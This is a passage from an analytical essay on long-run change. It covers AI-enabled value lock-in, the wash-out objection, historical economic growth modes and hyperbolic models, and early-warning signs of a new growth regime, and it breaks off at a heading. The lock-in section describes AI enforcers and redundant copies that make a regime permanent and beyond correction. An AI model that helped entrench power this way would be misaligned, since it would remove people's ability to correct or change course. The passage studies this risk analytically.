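| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The riskier change has a 90% chance of lasting a century, so someone living through the first century of either change would probably see no difference. But the safer change matters a thousand times as much if its yearly significance stays the same.

The gap widens if the change is spreading. In one of Tarsney's models, settlers move outwards from Earth in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. If stars were evenly spaced and settlement began at once, total value would be proportional to 1/h^4, so cutting h from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 would multiply it by a trillion. The real increase would be smaller because stars thin out beyond the Milky Way.

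History can't show that a human institution has such a small h. To be 95% confident from survival alone that an institution's yearly risk of failure was below 1 in 1,000,000, we would need to see it survive for about three million years. Anyone who claims that a future institution could last that long has to explain what would keep it in place.

### How advanced AI could preserve goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, could make institutions or values very hard to change for a very long time. They call this lock-in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) illustrates the argument with a dominant world power that writes a constitution, trains an AI to enforce it, and puts that AI in charge of police and military robots.

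The first part of the argument is that software can copy values as exactly as it copies skills. Rulers die, and their successors reinterpret or abandon their wishes, but an AI enforcing those wishes could still be working, unchanged, in a million years. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the government with copies of his mind. A regime could also design the preferences of each new generation, and people might alter themselves so that no evidence could change their beliefs.

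Exact copying also preserves mistakes. Engineers would have to give the AI the right goal at the start, without fully understanding how it works. The enforcer would also have to apply its constitution to situations the writers never foresaw, and the writers might have hated the results.

Error correction protects the AI against damage and drift. To guard against damage, the regime could keep copies of the AI in many places. Because an AI that keeps learning may change, the regime could also periodically reload the original and ask it whether later versions still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

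Suppose that each year accidents have a 1% chance of destroying each copy, and that the regime replaces lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing every copy in the same year is then 1 in a million with three copies and 1 in 10 billion with five. But these figures apply only if the copies fail independently. If a shared flaw or a coup had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling all the copies in any given year, h would be at least that high however many copies there were.

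Rivals are the remaining threat to a regime's permanence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel uses this idea to define lock-in, saying that an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they never change. No outside power could conquer or outcompete such a regime, so it would avoid a common cause of political change.

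Forethought argues that lock-in could happen even without a singleton. Two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them. Star systems might also be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first owners could keep them indefinitely. The rule for sharing them out, such as first come, first served or an auction, would then affect who held power for as long as the stars lasted. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers invented ways around them. Forethought expects that a civilisation will eventually have discovered nearly everything it can, after which no new weapon will upset the balance between attack and defence. Nobody knows whether that final balance would favour defenders.

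In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that the philosopher William MacAskill's case for lock-in needs one power to take over and impose its will everywhere. He thinks only one scenario comes close, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else, and he doubts that this would happen. He adds that even such a power would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This second objection is weaker, because a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed.

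A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10% per period, the chance of lasting through 20 periods, or about 10 million years, is only 12%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more periods pass. For the regime to have a chance of being permanent, the yearly risk has to fall by more than half each time the period doubles.

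Forethought estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and describes his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

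### Lock-in and extinction as ends to adaptation

Extinction ends adaptive change by removing the population that adapts, but lock-in could also end it in a surviving population by preventing new variants from appearing or spreading. A locked-in society would preserve its existing information extremely well but would no longer gain any.

Most forms of lock-in would be less complete. A permanent ban on one weapon would leave people free to change almost everything else, and could protect adaptation by preventing a war that killed everyone. Even a regime with fixed values might keep making scientific discoveries until none were left. Adaptation would stop only if the regime also controlled what people and machines could learn or try.

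Human extinction might not end adaptation on Earth. Forethought estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation if people died out but most other mammals survived. If that didn't happen, it estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Together, these guesses leave at most about a one in four chance that the region stays empty. The first guess seems high if, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest, intelligence was a hard step, though other mammals have already passed the earlier steps.

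A worldwide lock-in could be more final than human extinction, because an AI that enforced one constitution everywhere might also stop any new intelligent species from developing. Only the destruction of all life would end adaptation on Earth more thoroughly.

### Whether present effects wash out

The wash-out objection holds that unforeseeable later events will swamp the effects of anything people do now. Philosophers usually raise it against longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. Tarsney notes that political and economic experts sometimes forecast little better than chance, that forecasts get worse over longer periods, and that few people have correctly predicted the effects of their actions even centuries ahead.

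He makes the objection precise with what he calls exogenous nullifying events. A negative one destroys the state that somebody worked to bring about, as when a war wipes out a civilisation that an earlier generation had saved. A positive one brings about the same state without that person's help, as when a new intelligent species evolves on an empty Earth. After either kind of event, the earlier action no longer makes a difference. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, then:

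expected benefit of an action = change in the probability of success × total over all future years of (value in year t × e^(−rt))

The rate r can be much higher than h because it also counts the ways the same thing would have happened anyway. Suppose a good institution has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of collapsing each year, but if it didn't exist, someone else would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of founding the same one. The institution lasts a million years on average, but its founder makes a difference for only about 1,000 of them.

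Tarsney applies the model to a charity with $1 million to spend. It could fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, or research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation. He assumes, as a cautious minimum, that humanity would raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on survival for that whole time. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

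Even this tiny change can outweigh the public health programmes if the future is large enough, but estimates of the future's size vary enormously. In one of Tarsney's scenarios, people live on planets much as they do now, with 300 million around the average star. In another, computers use nearly all of each star's energy to run the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives per star. Someone who gave the second scenario a one in a trillion chance would still expect about 30,000 times as much value from it as from the first.

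His conclusion is therefore mixed. The case for trying to influence the far future looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. On some plausible views of the world, though, it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits, and many people don't think such small chances should decide what they do. Uncertainty about r has a similar effect, because most of the expected benefit can come from a small chance that r is very low.

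Forethought replies that a turbulent past doesn't guarantee a turbulent future, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Death, imperfect inheritance of values, new inventions and conquest have caused much of the turbulence so far, and advanced AI could weaken all of these causes. Tarsney is more cautious about assuming that danger will fall. The risks that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new abilities may keep bringing new risks.

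The objection applies more strongly to steering the future than to ranking changes by importance. An event can have enormous effects even if nobody could have predicted or planned them. No organism intended to create the oxygen-rich atmosphere, and oxygen-producing photosynthesis has survived the 2.3 billion years since. That record alone would suggest that the yearly risk of losing it is below about 1 in 770 million. This estimate is probably too low, because nobody would be here to make it if photosynthesis had disappeared. Still, biology provides better evidence than politics that an adaptive change can last for a billion years. Photosynthesis lasted without anyone enforcing it because countless separate lineages needed it to survive, whereas a locked-in constitution would last only as long as its guardians kept working.

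## What the growth record suggests about a next change

Several candidates would make the world economy grow much faster, for instance by multiplying AI researchers or letting employers copy workers. Growth has sped up before, with farming and again with industry. Some researchers have tried to estimate from that record when growth will next speed up and by how much, without specifying which technology would cause it.

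### Estimating output before anyone recorded it

Gross world product is the value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody measured it for most of history, so researchers multiply estimates of world population and average income. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes his income estimates mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose figures go back to the year 1. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes an average income of $400 a year, about enough to survive on. He fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His estimate of average income therefore dips slightly in the century of the Black Death, although survivors in Europe probably became richer.

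The economist Brad De Long used a different rule to build a series going back a million years. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when incomes were higher, so he inferred ancient incomes from ancient population growth. His series shows average income rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates show it falling from $467 to $453.

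Errors in population matter more, because most people lived near subsistence until about two centuries ago. One database puts the uncertainty in world population at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates seldom differ by more than 30%, but that is mostly because later researchers copied or adjusted earlier figures. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace the figures that the economist Michael Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a classic 1993 study. As far as he could tell, they all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

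Such errors greatly change estimated growth rates. Suppose world population is estimated at 200 million in the year 1 and 400 million in 1500, a doubling time of 1,500 years. If the first number should have been 300 million, the doubling time was about 3,600 years. If it should have been 133 million, the doubling time was about 950 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides economic history into growth modes, long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. The figures here are from the May 2000 version. Hanson took De Long's series, replaced the oldest population figures and fitted three modes to the resulting 54 data points. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains in the fossil record.

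| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 150 times | About 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 250 times | About 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times | More than 590 times |

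The entry for industry looks wrong, because factories are much older than 2020 and the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The explanation is the formula he used to combine an old mode with a new one:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. A large *a* makes the switch sudden, because the bigger mode accounts for nearly all output. A value close to zero makes the switch very gradual, because each mode makes the other more productive. The best fit for farming was 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, so on this model the economy was only about halfway from the farming growth rate to the industrial one in 2020.

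Hanson then assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as one of the previous three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of those factors gives a new doubling time of about 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times larger after a year. Hanson expects growth anywhere near this fast would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

Hanson's published estimate changed between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998) gave a range from one month to four years. The May 2000 abstract gave a doubling time measured in weeks, and the December 2000 abstract "weakly suggests" one measured in days. The change from weeks to days is smaller than it sounds, since 1.3 weeks is about nine days. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky quotes a later text of the paper that still gives "roughly two weeks or less".

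In the May 2000 version, Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four modes, adding one between farming and industry that doubled every 58 years. This model missed the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 1.7% for the three-mode version, so the two fit almost equally well. But with four modes, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore depends on how many modes one counts.

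The timing of the next change is even harder to estimate. If each mode multiplied output by about the same amount before the next one replaced it, industry's successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as animal brains did, its successor arrives in 2072. Hanson also counted only the doublings of each mode's own contribution while it was dominant, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

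Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900. It estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It therefore predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates. The test was fairly easy, though, because industry was well under way by 1900. Forecasting the next mode means predicting something that has not yet begun to affect the data.

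Growth between 2000 and 2019 is a further test of Hanson's numbers, which imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold as industry became dominant. According to Roodman, it doubled. De Long's series includes an allowance for improvements in the quality of goods, but the same allowance would raise the actual growth only to about 2.3-fold.

The hunting mode rests on very little evidence. Hanson put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. Those two numbers alone imply a doubling every 221,000 years, almost exactly the figure in the table. Roodman doubts both numbers. The 10,000 comes from genetic evidence about only the people who left living descendants. The half million appears to be an arithmetical slip, because the area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million. That is nearly three times a common estimate for 25,000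 BCE, so using it would leave no steady growth to fit.

Even perfect data would show only two transitions between economic modes. The third speed-up in the calculation compares the growth of an economy with the growth of animals' brains. Karnofsky considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern.

### Why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

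Instead of separate modes, growth might have sped up continuously because the economy was getting larger. More people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea at once, and better tools feed more people, who have more ideas in turn. A simple equation describes this loop:

growth per year = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. Dividing both sides by y gives a percentage growth rate of s × y^B. If B is 0, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the rate rises as y grows, and growth is hyperbolic.

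Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. When B is positive the waits shrink, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as the research feedback model does when r is above 1. That date is y₀^(−B) ÷ (s × B) years away, where y₀ is the starting size. For an economy that starts at size 1 and initially grows by 2.5% a year:

| B | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinite after |
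|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 years | 80 years | 160 years | Never |
| 0 | 28 years | 28 years | 28 years | Never |
| 0.55 | 23 years | 16 years | 11 years | 73 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 40 years |

The date is only a time by which the equation must have stopped working. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population and output and got a date of 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as a sign of a coming change of regime.

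### Von Foerster's doomsday

In the best-known use of this equation, *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted it to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They found a B of about 1, which made the population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They wrote that future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. MacEachern recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that the paper caused a sensation. It was also partly a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, points out that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", much as a thermostat limits temperature.

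The date has now passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. But the equation predicted population well for three decades. When B is 1, population doubles each time the years remaining fall by half, so it should have doubled between 1960 and 1993. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population in 1994 was higher than the equation predicted. The equation then predicted further doublings by 2010 and 2018, which did not happen. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

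The mathematician Joel Cohen says the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared, as the Slovenian news site 24ur reports in *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'* (2026). It therefore took about thirty years for slower growth to bring the population below the forecast. A forecaster who checked only the total population would have remained confident for most of that time.

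The failure shows that one equation with fixed numbers can't describe human population indefinitely. It also shows that the loop can break when people keep having ideas and producing more food but spend their higher incomes on things other than larger families. However, it doesn't rule out that population growth sped up in this way before 1960. Nor does it settle the matter for economic output, which can keep growing when population doesn't, provided that something else turns extra output into extra ideas.

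### Roodman's estimate for output

Roodman applies the same equation to world output. He posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but it is dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019, so it isn't a new forecast. His main improvement is to include random shocks at every moment, so the model produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve. The effects of shocks such as an epidemic or a lucky invention compound, because a change in the size of the economy changes how fast it grows.

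His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the model's possible futures reach infinite output by 2047, though this median year varies with the data. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
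| From 1 million BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BCE, stopped at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures make little difference to the predicted date. Roodman lowered them all and then raised them all, by up to the full uncertainty in the population estimates, and the median predicted year stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this only tests for errors that all run in the same direction. Recent data matter more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 moved the median 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047.

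Growth has been slower than the model predicts since about 1960. Ignoring random shocks, a curve with a B of 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged about 3.7% over the previous two decades. A commenter on Paul Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* observes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to 3.5%. With a B of 0.55, three doublings should have raised the rate from 6% to about 19%. The commenter suggests that the fastest growth may have already happened.

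Roodman acknowledges this misfit, and also that output grew faster during the Industrial Revolution than the model predicted. He doesn't expect infinite output either. He treats the result as an "outside view", meaning a forecast from the general pattern of past cases, to weigh against forecasts that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He argues that standard economic models produce steady growth mainly by assuming it, and that they become unstable when every input, including technology, depends on output. The instability can also lead to decline. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, output began to explode and then fell to zero.

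### Continuous acceleration or a single jump

Garfinkel considered whether growth accelerated continuously or changed pace once, around the Industrial Revolution. He found almost no evidence that the modern increase continued an older hyperbolic trend. If anything, the more reliable datasets were slightly inconsistent with one. He is confident that growth sped up over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks we know little about growth before then.

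Christiano replied that the data from the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration. Growth has clearly sped up since 1500, when the data are better, and a series of three fixed rates fits that period badly. He also prefers the hyperbolic model because it needs fewer adjustable numbers. This is a fair criticism, since Hanson's fit uses eight. Hanson's three-mode model missed the data by 1.7% on average and the best hyperbolic curve missed by 10%, but neither error means much if the data could be wrong by 75%.

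In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman says that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, although any B above 0 leads to infinity. Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, perhaps all of them in the past, but notes that Hanson's pattern would also lead to infinity if it continued. A mode that doubled every two weeks could give way within months to one that doubled in hours. Garfinkel favours the alternative that each era may have had irregular growth below some rough maximum, in which case there is no pattern to continue.

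What the growth record suggests also depends on which period one extrapolates from. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives the dates at which growth would have become infinite if the trend in each period had continued. Growth between about 0 and 500 CE implied a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implied about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied the late twentieth century. Even with perfect records, a forecaster in the year 500 could have been wrong by centuries.

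### Equal steps instead of equal percentages

The newest evidence is about productivity, and it conflicts with both exponential and hyperbolic growth. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant amount, which corresponds to a B of −1, rather than by the roughly constant percentage that economists usually assume. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

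If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it rose by about 0.025 each year. That increase was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. On this account, what economists call the productivity slowdown is the decline in percentage growth that results from equal yearly increases.

To test this, they repeatedly used each model to forecast US productivity ten years ahead, with data from 1890 to 2022. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% weight. The evidence hardly changed that until about the 1970s, but by 2022 nearly all the weight had moved to the equal-steps model. The equal-steps model also gave better forecasts for most of the 23 countries they examined, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60% larger. The result for China was unclear.

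The finding is a serious problem for anyone who expects present trends to accelerate on their own. If productivity keeps rising by equal steps and population levels off, the percentage growth of output should eventually fall. But Jones and colleagues claim only that equal steps are a useful approximation, and they can't rule out mild acceleration. Total output can also grow faster than productivity, because population and capital grow too.

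The size of the steps can also change. In the United States they became about three and a half times as large between the 1920s and 1950, and neither model predicted the increase. Philippon (2022) suggests in *Additive Growth* that earlier growth followed a series of straight lines, each with a different step. Over a long period, a series of ever steeper lines could look much like a hyperbola. Additive growth therefore describes the time between changes better than exponential growth does, but it does not predict the next change.

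### Size, timing and cause

The record is most useful for judging whether a large increase in growth is possible. World output took many centuries to double in the farming era and recently doubled in 19 years. No plausible error in the early data would remove such a large difference. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth do not rule out another increase.

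The size of the increase is much less certain. Hanson has also modelled what would happen if machines could do people's work. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes the result as growth of 45% a year, which would double the economy every 18 months. That is almost forty times slower than doubling every two weeks. The 18-month figure depends on assumptions about what machines could do, which can be checked as the technology develops, but nobody knows why the ratio between past modes that gives the two-week figure should hold again.

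The estimated timing of another change depends on whether its chances accumulate with years or with growth. Hanson's data contain two transitions between economic modes in about two million years. If a transition is equally likely in any year, the chance of another in the next century is about 1 in 10,000. The same data contain about 26 doublings of output. If a transition is equally likely during any doubling, and output continues to double every 19 years, that chance is about one in three. The second method seems better because a larger economy probably gives people more opportunities to discover something new, but two transitions are too few to predict a date for the next one.

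A growth series is weakest as evidence about cause. Population and output rose together for thousands of years, and von Foerster couldn't have predicted from that record alone that richer people would choose to have fewer children. Likewise, we can't tell from it whether AI or emulated workers could make up for those lower birth rates by turning extra output directly into extra researchers. Answering that requires evidence about the technologies themselves.

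Faster growth wouldn't necessarily mean that something had rivalled human intelligence, since human culture produced both farming and industry, which also sped up growth. In Hanson's table, only the step from animal brains to hunting resembles the arrival of human intelligence, and that step has the weakest data. A rival that displaced people instead of trading with them might appear in these figures only as a collapse in output.

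## Signs that could reveal such a change early

Growth statistics show a change only after it has begun to affect the whole economy. To look for earlier signs, we can take past changes whose outcomes we know and ask what an observer could have measured before they happened.

### What past observers could have measured

A biologist studying toolmakers two million years ago would have learned little from counting them. Even if the hunting population doubled every 224,000 years, as Hanson's disputed figures imply, it grew by only about 0.3% in a thousand years. A better test would have been to raise some of the young with plenty of stone but no adults, and see whether they worked out the group's techniques. If they couldn't, the group must have been passing the techniques on through something other than genes.

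But bumblebees would pass this test too, since some learned from a demonstrator how to open a box that no untaught bee opened. The biologist would also have had to check whether the techniques kept improving. But the earliest stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, so even a careful biologist would probably have put the toolmakers in the same category as the bees.

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may begin as a small sector that already grows at about the rate the whole economy will reach later. In his example, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years after that, while world output in 1750 took around a century to double. When Hanson wrote, world output was also doubling about every 15 years.

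A fast-growing sector could be visible long before it noticeably raised total growth. Suppose a sector makes up 0.01% of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 100. It would take nearly 120 years to reach 1% of the economy, and by then total growth would have risen only from 0.69% to 0.73% a year. It would make up half the economy after about 235 years.

Hanson calls his evidence weak. The match depends on what one counts, since the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He also chose journals already knowing that science had turned out to matter. He points out that activities growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down when they run into its limits.

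In the 1850s, someone looking for the next growth mode might have chosen ships. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. In the same period, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

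### Measuring the candidate signs

These cases and the earlier account of what makes a change new suggest four signs to look for.

| Sign | What to measure | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A small sector growing at the later rate | Doubling times of narrow activities, compared with the whole economy | Most fast growth soon slows |
| A new inheritance channel | Whether improvements reach successors without passing through genes or human teaching | The channel may carry only a few simple traits |
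| A falling cost of copying | The full cost of one more working copy of a skill | Cheap copying may only spread existing culture |
| Loss of dependence on the older system | How long the new system keeps working and improving without help | A change can be enormous without full independence |

The history of books shows why a falling cost of copying is not enough to identify such a change. After printing with movable type reached Europe in the mid-fifteenth century, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. The real price of books also dropped sharply, but it had dropped by a similar amount not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment, so price alone wouldn't have revealed the importance of the press. Industrial growth was still about three centuries away, and the press was part of human culture, an existing kind of inheritance. A falling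 cost of copying therefore suggests how fast something could spread, but it doesn't show that a new kind of inheritance has begun.

An inheritance channel is harder to measure, but AI developers could look for one in their own records. They could trace each improvement in a new system to its source and count those that no person wrote, selected or approved. One such improvement would be weak evidence, but the evidence would be much stronger if a growing share of improvements were of this kind, survived through several generations of systems and served as the basis for further improvements.

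Developers could test for dependence by withdrawing human help for a while. If engineers stopped approving changes for a month, their AI systems might keep improving, keep running without improving, or break down. Anthropic's index recorded no work without human involvement in August 2026, which suggests that present systems still need people. But complete independence is too strict a requirement, since human culture still relies on genes to build brains. A more useful measure is how often the older system still determines which variants survive.

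That decision may be hidden in an ordinary rule, as in Rainey's account of a human–AI individual, so observers would have to watch both what AI systems can do and how people and companies hand them over.

### Jumps in technological trends

A sudden jump in performance might seem like an obvious warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) examined how often such jumps happen. The researchers searched for inventions that might have caused one, asked other people for suggestions, and then looked for data on related measures, such as the height of the tallest building.

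They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five years and ended up 95 years ahead of the trend. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress. Twelve, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Because AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, it treats 32% as a rough upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates about 4 in 50 technologies, or 8%, and suggests that even this may be too high.

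Some of the jumps had causes that were visible in advance. For example, the speed and range of planes improved for years before a plane broke the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. But planes couldn't compete for the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

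Missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast this.

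Anyone who watched only explosives would have had much less warning of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The recent discovery of nuclear fission and the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, were better signs.

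Theory can also give false reassurance. Physicists thought their best theory of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, ruled out any that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 they found one that worked at more than 90 degrees above it.

A jump is a poor guide to lasting importance, however. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres, most of it in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in syphilis deaths after penicillin, or in book prices after the printing press. Jumps were most common in narrow features of products, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends.

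Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant here, because farming and industry changed how fast output grew. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump would be a good reason to start measuring whether progress continues at a new rate.

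### Statistical warnings of tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs they could detect without knowing what is about to change. They study tipping points, where a gradual change in conditions makes a system shift abruptly. A clear lake, for instance, can absorb fertiliser for years and then quickly turn green with algae.

The method relies on critical slowing down, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain through the time a system takes to recover. Picture a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming flatter. Each push moves the ball away from the centre, and it takes longer and longer to roll back. In the simplest version:

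next distance from normal = a × present distance from normal + random disturbance

Here *a* is a number below 1 that gets closer to 1 as recovery slows. It is also the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each observation resembles the one before. Disturbances then pile up before the system can absorb them, so the variance, a measure of how widely the observations scatter, rises too:

variance = variance of the disturbances ÷ (1 − a²)

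| a | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance, relative to the disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The pattern does occur under controlled conditions. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes experiments in which populations of yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached collapse. In another experiment, researchers added a predator to one lake and used a neighbouring lake as a control. The warning signals appeared before the first lake's food web shifted.

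Field records have been less encouraging. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) split the plankton in each of nine lakes into two groups. They found the kind of tipping point the signals require in only four of the 18 resulting records, and most of the indicators predicted no better than chance.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for beehives in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Models of collapsing honeybee colonies showed the expected slowing down, but detecting it reliably took longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, the signals barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and a fall in average temperature did slightly better.

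Even with good data, the warning may come late or appear in only one of the affected systems. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), systems with several interacting variables may show the signals only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds that when one system tips and sets off another, it can happen that only the first gives a warning. If the same were true of AI research and the economy, economic data might look normal until research had already sped up.

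A more basic problem is that these indicators measure how well the existing state recovers, and an invention can replace that state without weakening it first. In the decades before steam power spread, a farming economy could have recovered from bad harvests as quickly as ever. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that critical slowing down doesn't occur when a single large shock causes the shift or when conditions change faster than the system can adjust. A major invention could be such a shock, or could change conditions that quickly. The indicators might still help show that an institution is failing under pressure from a new competitor, but they wouldn't identify the competitor.

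### The false-alarm problem

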